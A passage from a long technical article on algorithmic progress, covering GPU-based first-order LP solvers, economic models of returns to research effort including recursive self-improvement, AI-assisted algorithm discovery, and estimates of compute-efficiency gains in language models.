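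After the first iteration, a van's reduced cost is 200 − (2 × 60 + 90) = −€10, so the number of vans rises by 0.005 × 10 = 0.05. By the fourth, the plan has more than the optimal 1.8 vans but still fewer than the optimal 2.4 lorries, and the prices have started to fall toward €20 and €160. With these step sizes, reducing the error a thousandfold takes roughly 140 iterations, whereas the simplex method needed one iteration from the nine-van corner.

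But each PDHG iteration needs very little work. It multiplies one vector by A and another by Aᵀ, and the rest is additions and comparisons with zero. For the airline model LAU2, which has 101,377 non-zero coefficients, the two products take about 200,000 multiplications. A GPU can calculate the entries of each product at the same time because no entry depends on another. The program also doesn't have to store any factors. *Reinforcement Learning to Accelerate Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient for Linear Programming* (2026) points out that computing and storing factorizations can become prohibitive for very large LPs.

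### Restarts and the price in accuracy

Antonin Chambolle and Thomas Pock popularized PDHG in 2011, but the basic version can take too many iterations to reach the accuracy LP users expect. In *Practical Large-Scale Linear Programming using Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient* (2021), Applegate, Díaz and colleagues turned it into a practical LP solver called PDLP by adding presolve, row and column rescaling, step sizes that adjust during the run, and restarts.

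PDHG's plan and prices tend to spiral around the optimum, as the overshoot in the delivery problem suggests. The average of the points on one turn of the spiral is much closer to the optimum than the points themselves. PDLP keeps such an average and restarts from it when it has made enough progress. Later versions instead pull each new point slightly back toward the last restart point, which also damps the spiral.

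On 383 LPs from the MIPLIB 2017 collection, PDLP was 6.3 times as fast in geometric mean time as SCS, an earlier solver that also avoids the simplex and barrier methods. PDLP left 49 of the problems unsolved after an hour, compared with 227 for SCS. The target relative accuracy was 10⁻⁸ for both solvers.

Many later tests also report a looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴. On a €1,560 plan, a relative error of that size is about 16 cents, which is less than the uncertainty in most prices. But a plan with a small error in its cost may still not meet every requirement exactly. PDHG also normally doesn't end at a corner, so users who need a basis, for example to start branch and bound, still need crossover.

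*PDLP* (2025) describes "feasibility polishing", a way to reduce the first problem. It looks for a solution that meets the constraints almost exactly but may be slightly worse than the optimum. The researchers tested it on eleven LPs with between 125 million and 6.3 billion non-zero coefficients. On a single machine, PDLP with polishing solved eight of them within six days to a gap of 1 per cent, with constraint errors below 10⁻⁸. Without polishing, it solved only two. Gurobi's primal and dual simplex methods solved three, although they were designed for gaps much smaller than 1 per cent.

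### A gain that needs both columns

PDLP first ran on ordinary processors. According to Huang and colleagues, Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang then wrote a GPU version, cuPDLP, and a rewrite in C made it 50 per cent faster. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that the GPU versions consistently beat PDLP on ordinary processors, especially on medium-sized and large LPs.

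An invented example shows why neither hardware nor software can take the credit:

| | Ordinary processor | With a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex or barrier code | 100 s | 100 s |
| PDHG code | 400 s | 10 s |

The old code runs no faster on the GPU than on the ordinary processor, where the new code runs at a quarter of the old code's speed. The new code on the GPU is ten times faster than the old code on the ordinary processor. If the user buys the GPU first, the hardware contributes a factor of 1 and the software a factor of 10. If the user installs the new code first, the software contributes a factor of ¼ and the hardware a factor of 40. The interaction factor is 40, larger than the total speedup of 10.

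The software kept improving after the move to GPUs. *cuPDLPx* (2025) compares a newer solver of that name with cuPDLP on Mittelmann's 49 benchmark LPs, and *H-PDLP* (October 2026) includes cuPDLPx in a later test on the same set. These are the shifted mean times without presolve:

| Solver | Test | Solved at 10⁻⁴ | Mean time | Solved at 10⁻⁸ | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuPDLP | 2025 | 43 | 67 s | 40 | 220 s |
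| cuPDLPx, C version | 2025 | 48 | 19 s | 44 | 71 s |
| cuPDLPx | 2026 | 48 | 12 s | 45 | 38 s |

In the 2025 test, cuPDLPx was more than three times as fast as cuPDLP at both tolerances, and with presolve it was 6.8 times as fast at 10⁻⁴. The lower times for cuPDLPx in 2026 could come from a newer version, a faster GPU or different settings, so they are not evidence of better algorithms. In each row, the tighter tolerance took roughly three times as long. H-PDLP solved all 49 LPs at 10⁻⁴ but only 45 at 10⁻⁸, or 47 with presolve.

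Comparisons with a commercial solver depend heavily on the instance. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) tested five GPU codes and Gurobi on 18 large LPs at 10⁻⁸, with a limit of five hours. Some of the results were:

| Instance | Fastest GPU code | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|
| nucorsav | 3.2 s | 1,862 s |
| neos-3208254-reiu | 35 s | 641 s |
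| square41 | 90 s | 79 s |
| ivu06-big | 625 s | 25 s |
| dlr1 | 12,935 s | 413 s |

On at least nine of the 18 instances, one or more of the five GPU codes beat Gurobi, which failed or ran out of memory on three of those. Gurobi was faster than all five on at least seven. Comparing Gurobi with the best of the five on each instance somewhat favours the GPU codes, because a user would have to know in advance which one to run. A user with a mixture of problems would do best to keep both kinds of solver.

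The gain also doesn't carry over fully to integer programming. Each node of the search tree may need different computations, which GPUs handle poorly, and the dual simplex method already re-solves most of the nodes' LPs quickly. A GPU is most likely to help with the LP at the root, especially when it is so large that the search would otherwise hardly begin.

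## How much research effort the gains took

To forecast from a yearly rate of improvement, we need to know how research effort grew over the same period. Suppose two solvers both become 20 per cent faster every year, one with a constant team of ten and the other with a team that doubles every five years. If both teams then stay the same size, the first solver will probably keep improving at the same rate while the second improves more slowly than before.

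### The idea-production model

Economists relate progress to effort with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for whole economies:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here A is efficiency, so doubling A halves the computing needed for the same task. R is research effort, for example the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

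The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, θ · A^(−β) · R^λ. If β is 1 and research effort stays constant, each doubling of efficiency halves the yearly percentage gain.

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. To see why, take λ = 1 and rewrite the equation as

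d(A^β)/dt = βθ · R.

When λ = 1, each researcher-year adds the same amount to A^β. If the field started from a very low efficiency, A^β is proportional to the total effort so far, so A is proportional to that total raised to the power r, which here equals 1/β. For other values of λ, A is still proportional to total effort raised to the power r if effort has long grown at a steady rate.

For example, a team of ten that has worked for ten years has put in 100 researcher-years. Doubling this total twice brings it to 400:

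| r | Efficiency after 200 researcher-years | Efficiency after 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the starting level | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 2 times |

If the team stays at ten people, its total effort takes ten more years to double and another twenty to double again. With r = 1, efficiency then grows by about 7 per cent a year over the first ten years and 3.5 per cent a year over the next twenty. To keep efficiency growing at 7 per cent, the team would eventually have to double in size every decade.

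### If software did the research

Now suppose that programs do all the research on a fixed number of computers. Doubling their efficiency doubles research effort too, because the same computers can do twice as much work. Effort is then R = cA, where c is the stock of computing, and the growth rate becomes

θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the next two doublings take:

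- about 8.5 and 6 months if r = 2
- 12 and 12 months if r = 1
- 24 and 48 months if r = 0.5.

With r = 2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 41 months. No real program can be infinitely efficient, so the equation must become inaccurate before then.

The model also assumes that thinking is the only input to progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cautions that progress probably depends on experiments too, and that better software may not greatly reduce the computing those experiments need. If so, an r above 1 would not be enough for progress to accelerate. Most of the software in this history also doesn't feed back into its own development. A faster LP solver, for example, doesn't design the next one, so its value of r only describes how progress in the field responded to human effort.

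### Chess, the best-measured case

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for several kinds of software. Their best data come from the chess engine Stockfish. The project regularly measures how many Elo points it has gained, which gave them 255 measurements of output over about a decade. They counted every 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers test proposed changes to the engine.

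The best fit had λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. Doubling the number of tests therefore sped up progress by about 31 per cent, while each doubling of efficiency cut the growth rate by about 28 per cent at the same level of testing. Dividing λ by β gives r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold of 1, but a value slightly above 1 is also consistent with the data.

A common shortcut for estimating returns is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish that is 55 per cent divided by 23 per cent, or 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The shortcut fails for the ten-person team, whose efficiency doubled in ten years although its size did not change. It would divide 7 per cent by zero and make the returns look infinite. The method is reliable only when efficiency and effort have both settled into steady growth, or when λ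 is large.

Testing seems to have mattered. A model in which effort has no influence fitted significantly worse (p = 0.004), and including effort made the last fifth of the data about 16 times as probable. But people may also contribute more tests when the engine is improving quickly, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

Converting Elo points to efficiency gains at a fixed rate is another weakness. At that rate, the 631-point gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 equals an 82-fold gain, or 6.4 doublings, but Hippke measured only five doublings directly.

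### One data point per field

For solvers and computer vision, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over a decade or two. They measured effort by the number of different authors who had published on each subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of scholarly papers. They also made an estimate for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The doubling times for authors below follow from the published growth ratios:

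| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Ratio of growth rates | Median r | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Satisfiability | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |

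The interval for linear programming is too wide to constrain a forecast much. Doubling cumulative effort makes solvers 1.2 times as fast at the lower end and 8.5 times as fast at the upper end.

A single growth rate can't determine the three constants in the equation. That takes at least four measurements of efficiency at different dates, and more if progress is noisy. So the researchers started from a very broad assumption about r, with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent chance that it lay between 0.027 and 37.5. They then used the growth rate to narrow that range. The result still depends on the starting assumption, especially on how fast they expected each field to progress at first.

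Satisfiability is the only field whose whole interval lies above 1, but it also has the weakest measure of progress. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* says in its abstract that algorithms have had at least as much impact as hardware. The researchers inferred a two-year doubling time from that sentence and the usual two-year doubling of hardware speed. The paper's experiment counted solved instances, which don't convert directly into speed. In her summary of the contests, Grace put progress at 5 to 15 per cent a year. With the same growth in authors, that would give a ratio of roughly 0.6 to 2 instead of 4.17, though her data cover only a few years.

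The estimate for linear programming uses the ninefold speedup that Koch and colleagues measured, and a different period would give a very different result. Bixby's figures for 1988 to 2004 imply a speedup of 66 per cent a year. If the number of authors grew at the same rate then as it did later, the ratio would be about 7. For the decade after 2004, in which Bixby saw no significant improvement, the ratio would be close to zero.

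### Whose effort to count

Author counts are also a doubtful measure of effort. Many people who publish on linear programming use solvers to plan refineries or timetables, and their papers don't make the solvers faster. Commercial developers did much of the work that made solvers faster, but they have published only part of it. Timing is another problem, because much of the effort behind a jump like that of CPLEX 6.5 came long before the jump.

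For computer vision, the researchers counted only authors whose work also involved deep learning. Such a narrow count can grow very fast because it starts from a low base. If they had counted everyone in computer vision, measured effort would probably have grown more slowly, and r would have been higher.

None of the author counts includes computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. Suppose half the spending on LP research goes to people, whose number grows by 8 per cent a year, and half to computers for testing, whose capacity grows by 40 per cent. Research effort then grows by 24 per cent a year. Dividing the 12 per cent annual gain in LP speed by this figure gives r = 0.5, whereas counting only people gives r = 1.5. The choice of inputs alone can therefore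 move r across the threshold.

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort each triple every year, which gives r = 1. They say the spending shares are unknown, and their rough calculation suggests that AI does not yet contribute enough to AI research to sustain an acceleration by itself.

A longer series doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Erdil and colleagues also examined the productivity of the US economy, using yearly figures from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that their correlation was 0.974. The 66 yearly changes were only about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent changes would be. It wasn't even clear from the data that research effort had any influence (p = 0.13). If it did, r was about 0.25, well below the central estimates for software.

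Epoch AI, where the three researchers worked, gives the chess result the most weight and considers it weak evidence against self-accelerating progress. The chess result deserves that weight because its data are much better than those from the other fields, but it covers only one project and uses the number of computer tests to measure effort. Results from the other fields suggest higher returns. Together, the estimates are compatible with an r somewhat below 1 or well above it.

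The threshold also applies less directly to vision and reinforcement learning than to solvers. The solver figures measure running time, while the vision figure measures the computing needed for training and the reinforcement learning figure measures how many trials a program needs. The feedback model requires savings that let the same computers run more programs, and reducing training computation or trials doesn't necessarily do that.

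### AI systems that improved algorithms

Since 2025, researchers have used AI systems for part of the work on several of these algorithms. One of the best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced that year. Its language models propose changes to a program, and it keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test.

One of AlphaEvolve's first results concerned matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices ordinarily takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Using his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recounts that AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the matrices contain complex numbers. It matched the best known count for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and lowered it for 14. For a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix, for example, the count fell from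 66 to 63.

The saving compounds when a program repeatedly splits large matrices into smaller blocks. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each of six levels reduces the total by about 12 per cent. But these counts leave out additions and data movement, which could easily cancel such a small gain. The counts are easy to verify by expanding the formulas and comparing the result with the ordinary product.

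AlphaEvolve also contributed to the theory of multiplying very large matrices, where researchers look for the smallest exponent ω such that multiplying two N×N matrices takes roughly N^ω operations. Coppersmith and Winograd's method, which nobody has implemented, belongs to this line of work. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best known upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

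Their method treats the search for a better bound as an optimization problem, in which any solution that meets the constraints proves some bound on ω. The previous record came from a version with about 25,000 adjustable numbers. The researchers reformulated the problem so that parallel hardware could handle a version with 7 million, and solved it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the numbers in the direction that improves the result. This lowered the bound by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimization program, which lowered the bound by another 0.000065, about 40 per cent of the total gain of 0.000162. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, certified the bound themselves with exact arithmetic and had not released their verification code as of August 2026.

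Even for matrices with a million rows, the new exponent reduces the operation count by only about 0.2 per cent, ignoring constant factors. The last three improvements to the bound, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, were 0.000314, 0.000213 and 0.000162. Each was smaller than the one before, even though the latest used AlphaEvolve and a far larger computation. Three results are too few to estimate β, but they are consistent with progress on this problem becoming harder.

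For satisfiability, *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language-model agents plan and write changes to a complete solver. They started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and revised the code over dozens of cycles. The system checked each version for correctness and measured its performance on the 2024 competition instances. According to its developers, the resulting solvers outperformed the winners of the 2025 competition.

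The agents received no feedback from the 2025 instances, which makes this better evidence than a gain on the instances used for tuning. But the developers made the comparison themselves, and it isn't an official competition result. Competition entrants must submit their solvers before they know the instances, while someone testing afterwards can choose which versions to report. The agents also started from some of the best existing solvers, so their result builds on decades of human effort.

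Work on integer programming is at an earlier stage. *LLM4Branch* (2026) describes a system in which a language model searches for rules that decide which variable a solver branches on. Its developers report that rules found on small instances also worked on larger ones. They claim the best results among branching methods that run on CPUs, and results close to those of advanced GPU methods. These comparisons, too, are the developers' own, and they cover only one component of a solver. An independent test of complete solvers, like Mittelmann's, would show how much users gain. OptVerse lost first place when he reran his test, which is a reason to wait for such results.

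*Agentic MIP Research* (2026) aims to speed up solver research itself. Its agents write, check and test additions to the solver SCIP, looking for structures that a model expresses only indirectly. For example, a model may use many separate constraints to state that no two jobs can have the same time slot. Code that recognizes this rule can remove a slot from every other job as soon as one job takes it. On the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, the agents recovered such structures and wrote working code to use them. The system's developers also report that agents can discover techniques that SCIP did not yet include. These findings are the developers' own, and they show that agents can carry out such experiments but don't measure how much faster SCIP becomes.

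If agents do make experiments easier to run, they will increase research effort without adding any authors. Solvers could then improve faster even if the returns to research effort, r, stayed the same, and an estimate based on author counts would wrongly show r rising.

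## Measuring algorithmic progress in neural networks

The language models that now help researchers improve solvers have also become more efficient. Researchers measure a solver's efficiency mainly by its running time, and a neural network's usually by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Algorithmic progress in AI then means the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. By this definition, better training data counts as algorithmic progress because it also reduces the compute needed.

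### Retraining image classifiers to a fixed score

The closest AI counterpart to re-running old solvers is a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They rebuilt 15 openly available image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, a leading network of 2012. By 2019, the best of them needed 44 times less compute, an efficiency gain of about 72 per cent a year.

How important algorithms appear depends on the target score. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes them look unimportant, since an early model can reach it with a little more compute. An early model may need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard target, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress. Solver tests have the same problem when they include instances that the old solver never finishes.

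Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later estimated faster progress in computer vision. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives their result as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. The 80 per cent interval for that factor is about 1.8 to 6.

### A scaling law with a calendar in it

Retraining many generations of large language models would cost too much, so researchers mostly work from published results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a scaling law:

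L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss L measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D.

One widely used set of constants is E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the loss is 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58.

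The study accounts for progress by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year. Suppose better methods make each parameter and each token as useful as two were before. The same model then has a loss of 1.69 + 0.28 + 0.44 = 2.41. The old methods would have needed 2 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens to reach that loss. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the new methods need only a quarter as many.

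This statistical model, fitted to data on language models from 2012 to 2023, implied that the compute needed halved about every eight months. That is a factor of nearly 3 a year and about 22,000 over the period. Many forecasts of AI progress have since used the yearly figure.

The estimate of algorithmic progress is less certain than its wide use suggests. The model assumes that every developer has equally good software at any date. In Epoch AI's 2026 article *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the study's authors calls this assumption clearly false. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the model attributes some of the gains from their methods to compute, and the estimate is too low. The opposite pattern would make it too high. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the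 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Developers of recent models rarely publish a comparable loss, but they do publish benchmark scores. A single benchmark covers only a few years of progress, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model has a single capability C and each benchmark a single difficulty D, related by

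score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and s controls how quickly the score rises above that. Suppose an old benchmark has difficulty 1, a new one has difficulty 2.5, and s is 2 for both. A model with capability 1.75 scores 82 per cent on the old benchmark and 18 per cent on the new one. If enough models take both, researchers can use the results to work out how much harder the new benchmark is, and then compare a model that took only the old one with a model that took only the new one.

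The fitting program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. On the resulting scale, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Some of that improvement came from larger training runs. To separate it out, Ho and colleagues used the formula

C = k·ln F + b,

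where F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models of the same generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units.

Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. The central estimate is therefore that the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

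The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models give k = 0.20 and a factor of 4 a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give k = 0.12 and a factor of 20. If compute helps less, algorithms must explain more of the progress. Other methods applied to the same collection of results also give very different answers:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama models, most capable models over time | 6× | 1–50× |
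| k from Llama models, best algorithms over time | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models, most capable models over time | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10× | 2–400× |

The 2.7 figure is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so estimating k from all models at once attributes part of the algorithmic gain to compute. The Llama families avoid this problem, but they contain only twelve models, all from one company. The central estimate of 6 is therefore a reasonable guess based on limited data, and a factor of 3 is well within its range.

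### How fast others catch up

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, gives much higher figures because it estimates a different quantity, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after someone first reaches it.

Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. For each of a series of score thresholds, he picked out the models that used less compute than any earlier model to reach it. He then fitted a line to show how fast that minimum fell from 2023 to 2025. Some of the results were:

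| Index score reached | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |

The median over all thresholds was 16-fold a year. A weighted average on a logarithmic scale, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was almost 60-fold. His overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

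These lines are like a record of the virtual best solver, except that outsiders have to estimate most models' training compute, whereas a tester can time a solver directly. The method always selects the lowest value, so it also selects estimates that are too low by mistake. Scher found that a few wrong database entries caused early versions of the analysis to give rates as high as 200 times a year.

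An inefficient first model can also exaggerate progress, just as a weak first version of CPLEX could exaggerate progress in solvers. The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute, an implausibly large improvement for one week of algorithmic progress. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B explained the high overall result. Scher reran the analysis without them, which lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16. The commenter withdrew the objection but preferred the median, which seems the better summary when the lines are this uneven.

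The figure includes training gains that are partly offset by higher running costs, as with two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold per year. However, the newer model costs more to run because it generates long reasoning before answering, which uses many more tokens.

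Catch-up also includes distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute spent on the teacher. Distillation saves compute for a developer who can use an existing model as the teacher, but a developer trying to build the most capable model in the world has no better model to learn from.

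The catch-up rate is therefore relevant for predicting how soon smaller companies could reproduce today's best models. The Rosetta Stone estimate of 6 does not contradict that rate, because it is closer to what a leading developer gains from better methods at a given budget, and its main version excludes models known to be distilled.

Estimates based on prices are lower. One study of the price of running models found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with the older eight-month halving time and a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three estimates look similar, but the price study measures the cost of using models, while the eight-month figure concerns training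 them.

Epoch AI's 2026 article estimates that software progress across all stages of training amounts to a factor of around 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Its author calls this a best guess that might change from day to day. He previously used a central figure of 3, and raised it partly because the older estimate covered only pre-training, the first and longest stage, and not later stages such as training models to reason.

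### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

None of these estimates shows which inventions saved the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain using individual improvements.

They began with ablations, experiments in which a researcher removes or replaces one component to see what it contributed. Their test model was a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach:

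| Component | Compute saved by the newer version |
|---|---|
| Activation function, the non-linear step in each layer | 1.17× |
| Encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| Normalization (rescaling of values) before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67× |
| Schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

These modest savings did not multiply. Multiplying the efficiency losses from replacing each of four newer components with an older one gives a factor of 3.55. When the researchers replaced all four at once, they estimated a factor of only 1.33 from fitted curves and 2.7 from individual training runs, so the size of the discrepancy is uncertain. Multiplying separate gains can therefore overstate the total, as the chained CPLEX comparisons may have done.

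Switching off one method in a solver often understates its value, but these neural network experiments overstated the value of newer components. An old component may do badly in a network that developers designed around its successor. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the original.

The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. At the same loss of 5.3, the Transformer with all the tested improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part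 of the network for each token) brings the total gain to a factor of about 76, which still leaves a factor of about 290 unaccounted for.

### Two power laws

The missing factor could come from improvements that save more compute in larger training runs. To see how this works, take two designs that perform equally well at some small budget, and measure compute C as a multiple of that budget. Suppose the loss above the unavoidable minimum falls as

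- old design: C^(−1/15)
- new design: C^(−1/11).

Halving this excess loss takes 2¹⁵ times the compute with the old design but only 2¹¹ times with the new one:

| Excess loss | Compute, old design | Compute, new design | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 32,768 | 2,048 | 16 |
| 1/4 | 1.07 billion | 4.2 million | 256 |

The new design trained with budget C matches the old one trained with C^(15/11), so the efficiency factor is C^(4/11). Every tenfold increase in the budget multiplies this factor by about 2.3. An invention that makes each operation count double saves a factor of 2 at every budget. The gain from the new design grows with the budget, just as the gain from replacing an n² algorithm with a faster one grows with the size of the task.

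These exponents are close to the measured ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters on the same web text. The excess loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the change in slope came from the Transformer itself rather than later refinements.

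### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Another gain that grows with scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model and the data set 5.4 and 1.9 times as large, respectively. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that both should grow equally, to about 3.2 times their size for the same increase in compute. Researchers call this rule Chinchilla scaling, after the model the team trained.

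Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla law as correct and calculated how much compute the Kaplan rule would waste. Their formula gives a factor of about 1.1 at 10¹⁸ operations, 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴, so the error hardly matters in small experiments but wastes a lot of compute in large training runs. These figures estimate what the better rule could have saved. The actual savings are unknown because nobody knows how many developers followed either rule.

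### What the frontier gained and what small developers gained

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for leading training runs in 2023, the researchers attributed the gain since the LSTM as follows. The last column gives shares on a logarithmic scale:

| Change | Efficiency factor | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
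| Other improvements, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain. The total gain is a factor of about 2.1 a year and falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, other inventions or errors in the measured slopes could explain the difference.

The total has changed since the paper first appeared. Based on the earlier version, Epoch AI reported a factor of more than 20,000 at 10²³ operations. The revised paper still refers to gains in the "tens of thousands" for developers at the compute frontier, which is more than its figure for 2023. The phrase could be accurate for models that use more compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and extending the revised curves that far gives a factor of roughly 30,000.

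For a developer with only 10¹⁶ operations, the same analysis gives a gain of about 20-fold over a decade, or 35 per cent a year. Moore's law would have given 32-fold, or 41 per cent a year. Small developers therefore seem to have gained about as much from algorithms as from hardware, and far less from algorithms than the leading companies did. However, the 20-fold gain excludes improvements in data and tokenizers. If the published upper estimates for these, 3-fold and 1.68-fold, apply at small scale, the total is about 100-fold, and algorithms again contributed more than hardware.

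A yearly rate also depends on the baseline model, and larger compute budgets alone can produce a steady trend in measured efficiency. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. In the example with two power laws, growth at that pace raises the efficiency factor by 67 per cent a year even if nobody invents anything after the new design. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a rise of 63 per cent a year for a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers measured against LSTMs. Measured against ordinary Transformers, the same series is always twice as efficient, so its growth rate is zero.

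### A long extrapolation

The weakest part of this argument is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends their curve by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes would still account for most of the total.

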